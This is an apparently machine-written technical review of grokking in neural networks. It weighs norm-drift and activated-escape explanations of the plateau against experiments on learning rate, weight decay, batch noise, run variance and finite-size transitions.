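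Test accuracy may also be the wrong order parameter. In the theory of Rubin and colleagues, each hidden unit jumps between valleys, but the network's overall error can change gradually because some units may have jumped while others have not. A map of only loss and accuracy also may not show a barrier, because two networks with the same loss and accuracy can have completely different weights. A large volume at intermediate accuracy therefore does not guarantee that a path from the memorizing solution passes through it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their disagreement with Rubin and colleagues probably comes from the different networks and data.

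Ersoy and Wiesner mention the finding of Zhang and colleagues and offer their own mechanism as an alternative. They place the barrier in the regularized loss, whereas Zhang and colleagues had looked for one in the entropy. Both results can be true, but Ersoy and Wiesner did not look for a barrier in the regularized loss of a transformer. Their case for nonlinear networks rests on earlier work in which the error of such networks jumped as λ changed. Those jumps show that separate states exist, but not that a grokking network is trapped in one.

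The movement of the weights provides more recent evidence for the glass comparison. Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tunneling the Loss Landscape*, trained the same transformer on x² + y with the whole training set at each step. The distance the weights moved in 20 epochs fell about a hundredfold during the first 100 epochs and another hundredfold by the end of the run. Chan and colleagues also copied a network at different times and gave each copy slightly different noise. Copies made early drifted apart, while copies made later stayed almost identical for much longer. Physicists consider this dependence on age typical of a glass.

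During the plateau, the weights moved along a nearly straight path. This fits slow relaxation and norm drift equally well, but one would not expect it from a network that wanders around a valley until a chance series of steps carries it out. When Chan and colleagues disturbed the network by swapping 1% of the weights within each layer or by adding strong random noise, it generalized much sooner. Strong noise could help a network over a barrier, but it could equally speed up the network's search if there is no barrier.

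## Where the two accounts predict different things

The first-order account describes which of two states is favoured in equilibrium, but not how long the network takes to reach it. Activated escape is an additional hypothesis, in which the plateau lasts until noise carries the network over a barrier. Under norm drift, the plateau lasts because the weight norm changes slowly, with no barrier to cross. Drift and activated escape are competing explanations of the plateau, but either could occur in a network that has two states.

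| Change or measurement | Norm drift | Activated escape | First-order transition in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving η | Delay doubles | τ/τ₀ is squared | No delay to predict |
| Halving λ | Delay roughly doubles | Shorter delay if the trapped state has small weights, longer if it has large ones | Balance between the states shifts |
| Doubling B | Little change | τ/τ₀ is squared | Balance shifts if the noise changes |
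| Removing all noise | Delay remains | Network never leaves | State with the lowest regularized loss wins |
| Norm during generalization | Falls | Rises or falls, depending on the trapped state | Rises or falls |
| Reversing a control parameter | No jump in either direction | Hysteresis | Jump at the same value both ways |
| Repeating a run | Similar delays | Widely scattered delays | No delay to predict |

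The two accounts differ most in how the delay before grokking depends on the learning rate η. If the delay τ follows the Arrhenius law for a first-order transition, τ = τ₀ exp(E/T), with T proportional to η, then halving η squares the ratio τ/τ₀, so a ratio of 100 becomes 10,000. Measured in training steps, τ₀ also doubles. If the delay comes from slow decay of the weight norm, halving η only doubles the number of steps.

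In the linear network of Ersoy and Wiesner, the trapped state has small weights. With σ = 0.8 and λ = 0.03, escape raises the squared norm from nearly zero to about 2.5, because the network has to build a feature it lacks. Stronger weight decay also delays escape. Doubling a small λ raises the barrier eightfold, so if τ/τ₀ was 2, it becomes 2⁸, or 256. The slow-decay account instead predicts that the norm falls and that doubling λ halves the delay.

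In most experiments on modular addition with weight decay, the norm falls and stronger decay shortens the plateau, so this particular trap can't be what keeps those networks on the plateau. But a memorizing solution with large weights could also be a trap. Weight decay would then lower the barrier and shorten the plateau, as it does in the drift account, and the two accounts would differ only in exactly how the plateau's length depends on the strength of the decay.

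### The form of the dependence on η and λ

*Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (Xu, 2026) describes grokking as escape from a metastable regime, but the delays it reports resemble those expected from drift. Xu trained a two-layer transformer on six operations modulo 97, using AdamW with λ = 1 and B = 512, at six learning rates from 0.00003 to 0.01. The same four operations grokked at every rate. Averaged over those four, test accuracy reached 90% after about 2,700 steps at η = 0.001 and 136,000 steps at η = 0.00003.

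The learning rate fell 33-fold between these two settings, and the time rose 50-fold. If the time is proportional to (1/η) exp(E/T), with T proportional to η, the barrier is only about 0.4T at the lowest rate, which would hardly delay a network. A barrier of 5T at η = 0.001 would have been 167T at the lowest rate, and no run would have generalized.

The case for a metastable regime rests on the path the weights take during training. Xu found that a single direction accounted for 68–83% of the variation along this path in the attention layers. Xu also applied the gradient steps from two mini-batches in both orders and measured how far apart the resulting weights were. This difference is zero where the gradient is constant nearby, and it grows with the curvature of the loss. In all 12 standard runs that grokked, it began to rise 600–1,600 steps before generalization. It also rose, but much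 less, in runs that never generalized. A large difference shows that the loss is curved, but it does not establish that the loss rises between the memorizing and the generalizing solution.

Xu then periodically pushed the weights in random directions, by 50 to 500 times the length of a gradient step. Such pushes should help if the network generalizes by activated escape, but all 27 runs generalized at about the usual time. This is weaker evidence against a barrier than it seems, because the network has about 290,000 weights, and a random push 500 step lengths long typically moves them less than one step length along any particular direction, including the one that leads over the barrier. Chan and colleagues did make their network generalize sooner with strong random noise.

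In a further experiment, Xu shrank the part of each gradient outside the 16 main directions of the path. Removing three quarters of that part delayed generalization by 600–800 steps, and removing all of it prevented generalization in all 12 runs. So the network has to move in other directions too, which is consistent with both drift and escape. When Xu repeated the experiment with 16 random directions, there was almost no delay unless the part outside them was removed completely. But random directions contain almost none of the gradient, so partial removal mostly shrinks the whole gradient by a constant factor, which AdamW largely undoes.

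Varying the weight decay λ compares the two mechanisms more directly. In *Feature Lottery?*, Yang (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the addition table modulo 97, using the whole training set at every step and a learning rate of η = 0.001. All 18 runs, three at each of six values of λ, grokked within 200,000 steps. Yang fitted the grokking times with a power of λ, as drift would suggest, and with an exponential in λ, which describes activated escape if decay lowers the barrier in proportion to λ.

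| λ | Measured steps to grokking | Power-law fit | Exponential fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 147,167 | 151,987 | 88,238 |
| 0.2 | 88,033 | 65,006 | 67,823 |
| 0.3 | 38,150 | 39,554 | 52,132 |
| 0.5 | 22,433 | 21,152 | 30,800 |
| 0.7 | 16,633 | 14,006 | 18,197 |
| 1 | 8,900 | 9,047 | 8,263 |

The power law, with an exponent of −1.23, fits far better than the exponential. Their scores on AIC, a measure for comparing fits, differ by 19.3, and a gap of ten counts as strong evidence. Yang states that the power law is within about 10% everywhere, but it is off by 26% at λ = 0.2. The exponential has a more basic problem, because it levels off at about 115,000 steps as λ goes to zero, and the networks at λ = 0.1 took longer than that. A barrier that depended on λ in some other way could fit better, so the comparison excludes only the simplest form of activated escape.

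Yang concludes that the escape is "drift-dominated" but also calls the plateau metastable. The underlying theory is about a statistical probe that describes the network's hidden activity as a mixture of clusters. The cluster centres all coincide at first, but this arrangement becomes unstable once the clusters are narrow enough relative to the spread of the activity, which happened at about step 37 in the standard runs. Yang reads the plateau as a slow departure from this unstable point, at a rate set by weight decay. An unstable point has no barrier around it, so it isn't a metastable state in the usual sense.

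An instability in the probe also doesn't establish one in the network's own loss, because the probe only observes the hidden activity and has no effect on training. The same instability appeared equally early in runs without weight decay, none of which grokked. Yang takes those runs as proof that the network can't leave the plateau without decay, but they lasted only 50,000 steps, about a third of the wait before grokking at λ = 0.1.

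### Training without sampling noise

Without sampling noise or any other source of randomness, such as dropout (which switches off random units during training), gradient descent with small steps cannot leave a true local minimum. Yet the networks trained by Yang, by Nanda and colleagues, and by Gromov all generalized under these conditions.

These runs don't exclude a trap that disappears, since weight decay might slowly flatten the barrier until the network could leave without noise. The clamp experiments of Truong and colleagues address this possibility by holding the norm fixed. Their feedforward networks used the whole training set at every step and still generalized, even at 1.3 times the usual norm. A strict trap at that norm would have kept them from ever generalizing.

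The remaining objection is that AdamW, unlike gradient descent with small steps, can keep taking sizeable steps when the gradients are tiny. It also sometimes becomes unstable and changes the weights sharply, in events researchers call slingshots. These irregular steps could in principle carry a network over a barrier without any sampling noise.

Acharya and Dhakal (2026), in *Grokking as a Variance-Limited Phase Transition*, make such instabilities central to grokking. Their argument starts from a standard limit on the step size. Gradient descent can settle in a valley only if the curvature there is below 2/η, since otherwise each step overshoots by more than the last. For Adam, the condition becomes approximately

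curvature < (2/η)(√v + ε),

where v is the running average of the squared gradient and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Acharya and Dhakal propose that the generalizing solution lies in a valley too sharp for the optimizer to enter at first. The plateau lasts until v has grown enough to raise the limit.

They trained feedforward networks on the whole training set at each step, with η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1. For p = 41, the curvature at the generalizing solution was 721 times the initial limit, and the plateau lasted about 200,000 steps. The ratio is less striking than it sounds, because they calculated the initial limit from ε alone and left out v. A larger v makes Adam's steps smaller, which helps a network settle into a sharp valley and makes it harder to leave a flat one. This conflicts with their description of the growth of v as heating that drives the network out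 of its memorizing solution.

Acharya and Dhakal also report that adding random noise to plain gradient descent did not produce grokking, and conclude that grokking requires noise in the particular directions that Adam gives it. Their test changes the optimizer as well as the kind of noise. They ran it at p = 23 and p = 67, but their AdamW networks generalized after a long delay only for p between 29 and 59. At p = 23 those networks stagnated, and from p = 67 upward they generalized without a delay. Other groups have seen long delays at p = 97 and 113, so this pattern seems to depend on the set-up.

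Adam's instabilities may therefore substitute for noise in some runs, but they are not a general explanation. Gromov's networks grokked under plain gradient descent, and Musat's simulation produced a plateau with neither noise nor Adam. If the size of Adam's steps acted like a temperature proportional to η, raising η eightfold would shorten the wait by more than a factor of eight, because the network would move faster and the barrier would matter less. In the clamp experiments, the wait shortened by a factor of only 1.7 at the highest clamped norm.

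An effect of batch size would not by itself be evidence of a barrier, because sampling noise can also alter a drift. Luo, Gagné and colleagues (2026), in *A Stochastic-Geometric Theory of Scaling Laws in Grokking*, model Adam with coupled decay as a steady pull plus noise whose variance is proportional to η/B. In their picture, the starting weights lie on an outer shell, the memorizing solutions on a shell inside it, and the generalizing solutions in a core. The delay is the time a network takes to travel from the memorizing shell to the core. They derive that the squared norm at the first fit is approximately

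a + b(η/B) + c(η/B)²,

where a, b and c depend on the task and the weight decay. Noise thus changes where the drift starts, and it does so gradually, without the exponential sensitivity of the Arrhenius law.

When Luo and colleagues trained networks on permutations of five objects, ten times at each setting, the squared norm first fell and then rose as they increased η. The formula can produce this U-shape if b is negative and c is positive. They give a reason for those signs, but they fitted the constants, so the result supports the theory only modestly. The nested-shell picture also omits the early rise in the norm that Liu and colleagues saw in ordinary runs.

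*The Order Is The Message* (2026) describes another way batches can matter. The gradient at each step depends on where the previous batch moved the weights, so the order of the batches affects the path the weights take. Full-batch training keeps a fixed version of this effect and still groks, but slowly. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) also finds that batch size matters, though its full-batch runs kept dropout, so they were still noisy.

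### How much repeated runs differ

Activated escape over a single barrier also predicts how much the delay should vary between runs. The chance of escape is the same at every step, so the waiting times follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. If the average wait is 10,000 steps, about one run in ten should escape within 1,050 steps, and about one in ten should need more than 23,000.

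Measured delays vary much less. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, the standard deviation over 60 runs was about 19% of the mean. In Yang's sweep it was between 10% and 31%, but these figures are rough because there were only three runs at each λ. Different starting weights must also cause part of this variation, so chance escapes can explain even less of it.

A series of barriers would reduce the scatter, because long and short waits partly cancel. With n equal barriers, the standard deviation of the total wait is its mean divided by √n, so a standard deviation of 19% of the mean would require about 28 barriers. A network that crosses 28 small barriers would be hard to distinguish from one that drifts. Ersoy and Wiesner ran 50 random seeds at each learning rate, enough to examine the distribution of escape times in their trapped networks, but they fitted only the averages.

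### A transition in the amount of data

The evidence against activated escape leaves open whether networks have two distinct states in equilibrium. In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for a transition as they varied the fraction of the table used for training. One steep curve cannot establish a transition, because even a true jump is slightly rounded in any finite system. Physicists therefore compare systems of different sizes, since a true transition sharpens without limit as the system grows, while a smooth crossover stops sharpening.

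Bi and colleagues used the modulus p as the size of the system. They trained a two-layer transformer on addition, with 50 random starts for every combination of p and training fraction. Their first sweep covered 13 primes from 53 to 251. A finer one covered six primes from 149 to 397, at fractions from 36% to 46%. The order parameter m compares how much of the variation in the network's hidden activity lies along its five strongest directions with how much lies along all the others:

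m = log(variation along the top five / variation along the rest).

It is large when the network has concentrated its activity in a few directions, which tends to happen when it learns the circular representation.

As p increased, m rose more steeply with the training fraction. The variance of m between runs peaked near the steepest part, and the peak grew with p. In the finer sweep, a power law fitted the peak's growth better than a curve that levels off, by 16.8 in AIC. With six primes, this means the power law's squared error was about 16 times smaller.

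Bi and colleagues conclude that the data strongly disfavour a smooth crossover. However, the levelling curve they tested, A(1 − e^(−bp)), cannot grow faster than linearly in p. If the true peak grows faster than that at first and levels off only at much larger p, their test would reject a crossover even though one exists.

To locate the transition and look for signs of its order, they calculated the Binder cumulant,

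U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩/(3⟨m²⟩²),

where the brackets denote averages over runs. Curves of U for different p should cross at the transition, and they did so near a training fraction of 42% in the finer sweep and 39% in the first.

Near a first-order transition, some runs should end in one state and some in the other, so the distribution of m should have two peaks. U can then become negative. For example, if m were large in a fifth of the runs and zero in the rest, ⟨m⁴⟩/⟨m²⟩² would be 5 and U would be −0.67. Bi and colleagues extrapolated the lowest values of U to infinite p and obtained −0.67 ± 0.11 in the finer sweep, which looks like a first-order transition. But the distribution of m had only one peak at every setting they examined, and a single peak with a long tail can also make U negative. The extrapolated value in the first sweep was close to zero, which fits a continuous transition better. Bi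 and colleagues therefore leave the order of the transition unresolved.

The value of U also depends on the zero point chosen for m. Here m is zero when the top five directions carry half the variation, a point with no special meaning for the network. Negative values of U are therefore harder to interpret than they would be for a magnet, where zero magnetization has a clear physical meaning.

Even a clear first-order result would not establish that a network jumps between states during training. Bi and colleagues averaged m over the end of each run and compared runs with different amounts of data. They did not examine how m changed over time or whether the network met a barrier.

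Their runs also stopped at 40,000 steps, so some of the networks near the boundary may only have been slow to generalize. Suppose each percentage point less data lengthens the delay by 45%, in the middle of the range Power and colleagues found on another task. A cut of less than four points would then lengthen a 10,000-step delay to more than 40,000 steps. Networks trained on less data than that would still be memorizing when the runs ended, which could look like a boundary between two states.

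The larger primes also had less training when measured in passes through the training set. With batches of 512, 40,000 steps amount to about 310 passes at p = 397, compared with more than 10,000 at p = 53. Repeating the sweep with much longer runs would help distinguish the two accounts, because a boundary caused by slow training would move toward smaller fractions, while a boundary between equilibrium states would stay in place.

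### When drift leads to a jump

Drift could also bring a network to a first-order jump. The following example is an invented illustration, not a model of any network in these studies. Let x be an order parameter that is negative when a network memorizes and positive when it generalizes, and let r stand for a norm that weight decay slowly reduces. Suppose that x moves much faster than r and always settles at the bottom of a valley of

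V(x) = x⁴/4 − x²/2 + (r − 1)x.

If r starts at 3 and decays freely with ηλ = 0.001, it equals 3e^(−0.001k) after k steps.

| Step | r | Valleys of V |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | One valley, at x = −1.52 |
| 773 | 1.385 | A second valley appears at x = 0.58 |
| 1,099 | 1 | The valleys, at x = −1 and x = 1, are equally deep |
| 1,585 | 0.615 | The first valley vanishes at x = −0.58, leaving one at x = 1.15 |

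Without noise, x stays in the first valley for 486 steps after the second becomes deeper, and during those steps its state is metastable. When the first valley vanishes, x moves quickly from −0.58 to 1.15. Noise could carry x over the barrier somewhat earlier, but the move does not require noise.

The change is a first-order jump, but the drift of r determines when it happens. Halving η or λ doubles every step count in the table, so a delay proportional to 1/(ηλ) is compatible with a first-order jump. Grokking without noise and similar delays in repeated runs are also compatible with one. These observations are evidence against a long wait for a random fluctuation to trigger the jump, but not against the existence of two states.

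The clamp experiments limit how far the example applies. Without noise, x would stay in the first valley forever if r were held above 0.615. But the clamped networks of Truong and colleagues generalized at every norm in their main experiment, so the total norm cannot correspond to r in those networks, at least over the range they tested. Some other slowly changing quantity, such as the direction of the weights, might still correspond to r.

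One test would be for hysteresis. If r rises again after the jump, x stays in the second valley until r passes 1.385, more than twice the value at which it first jumped. Testing a real network for this would mean taking one that has already grokked, raising its norm or reducing its data in small steps, and checking whether it returns to memorizing at a different point from where it grokked. Finding that the network keeps generalizing when weight decay is switched off would not be enough, because a drifting network would also stay in place with nothing to move it.

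Ersoy and Wiesner's sweep of λ comes closest to such a test, but it is incomplete, and their appendices disagree about its direction. One describes training at λ = 0 and then raising λ in small steps, while another describes lowering it. The direction matters because their formula gives jumps near the measured values only when λ rises. Sweeping λ in both directions and plotting the two curves together would show the full loop.

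The duration of the late rise in test accuracy can also distinguish the two accounts, without any intervention. In the invented example, how long the jump takes depends mainly on how fast x moves, so halving λ would double the length of the plateau but lengthen the rise much less. In the diagonal network of Lyu and colleagues, which has no barrier, halving λ doubles the length of both.
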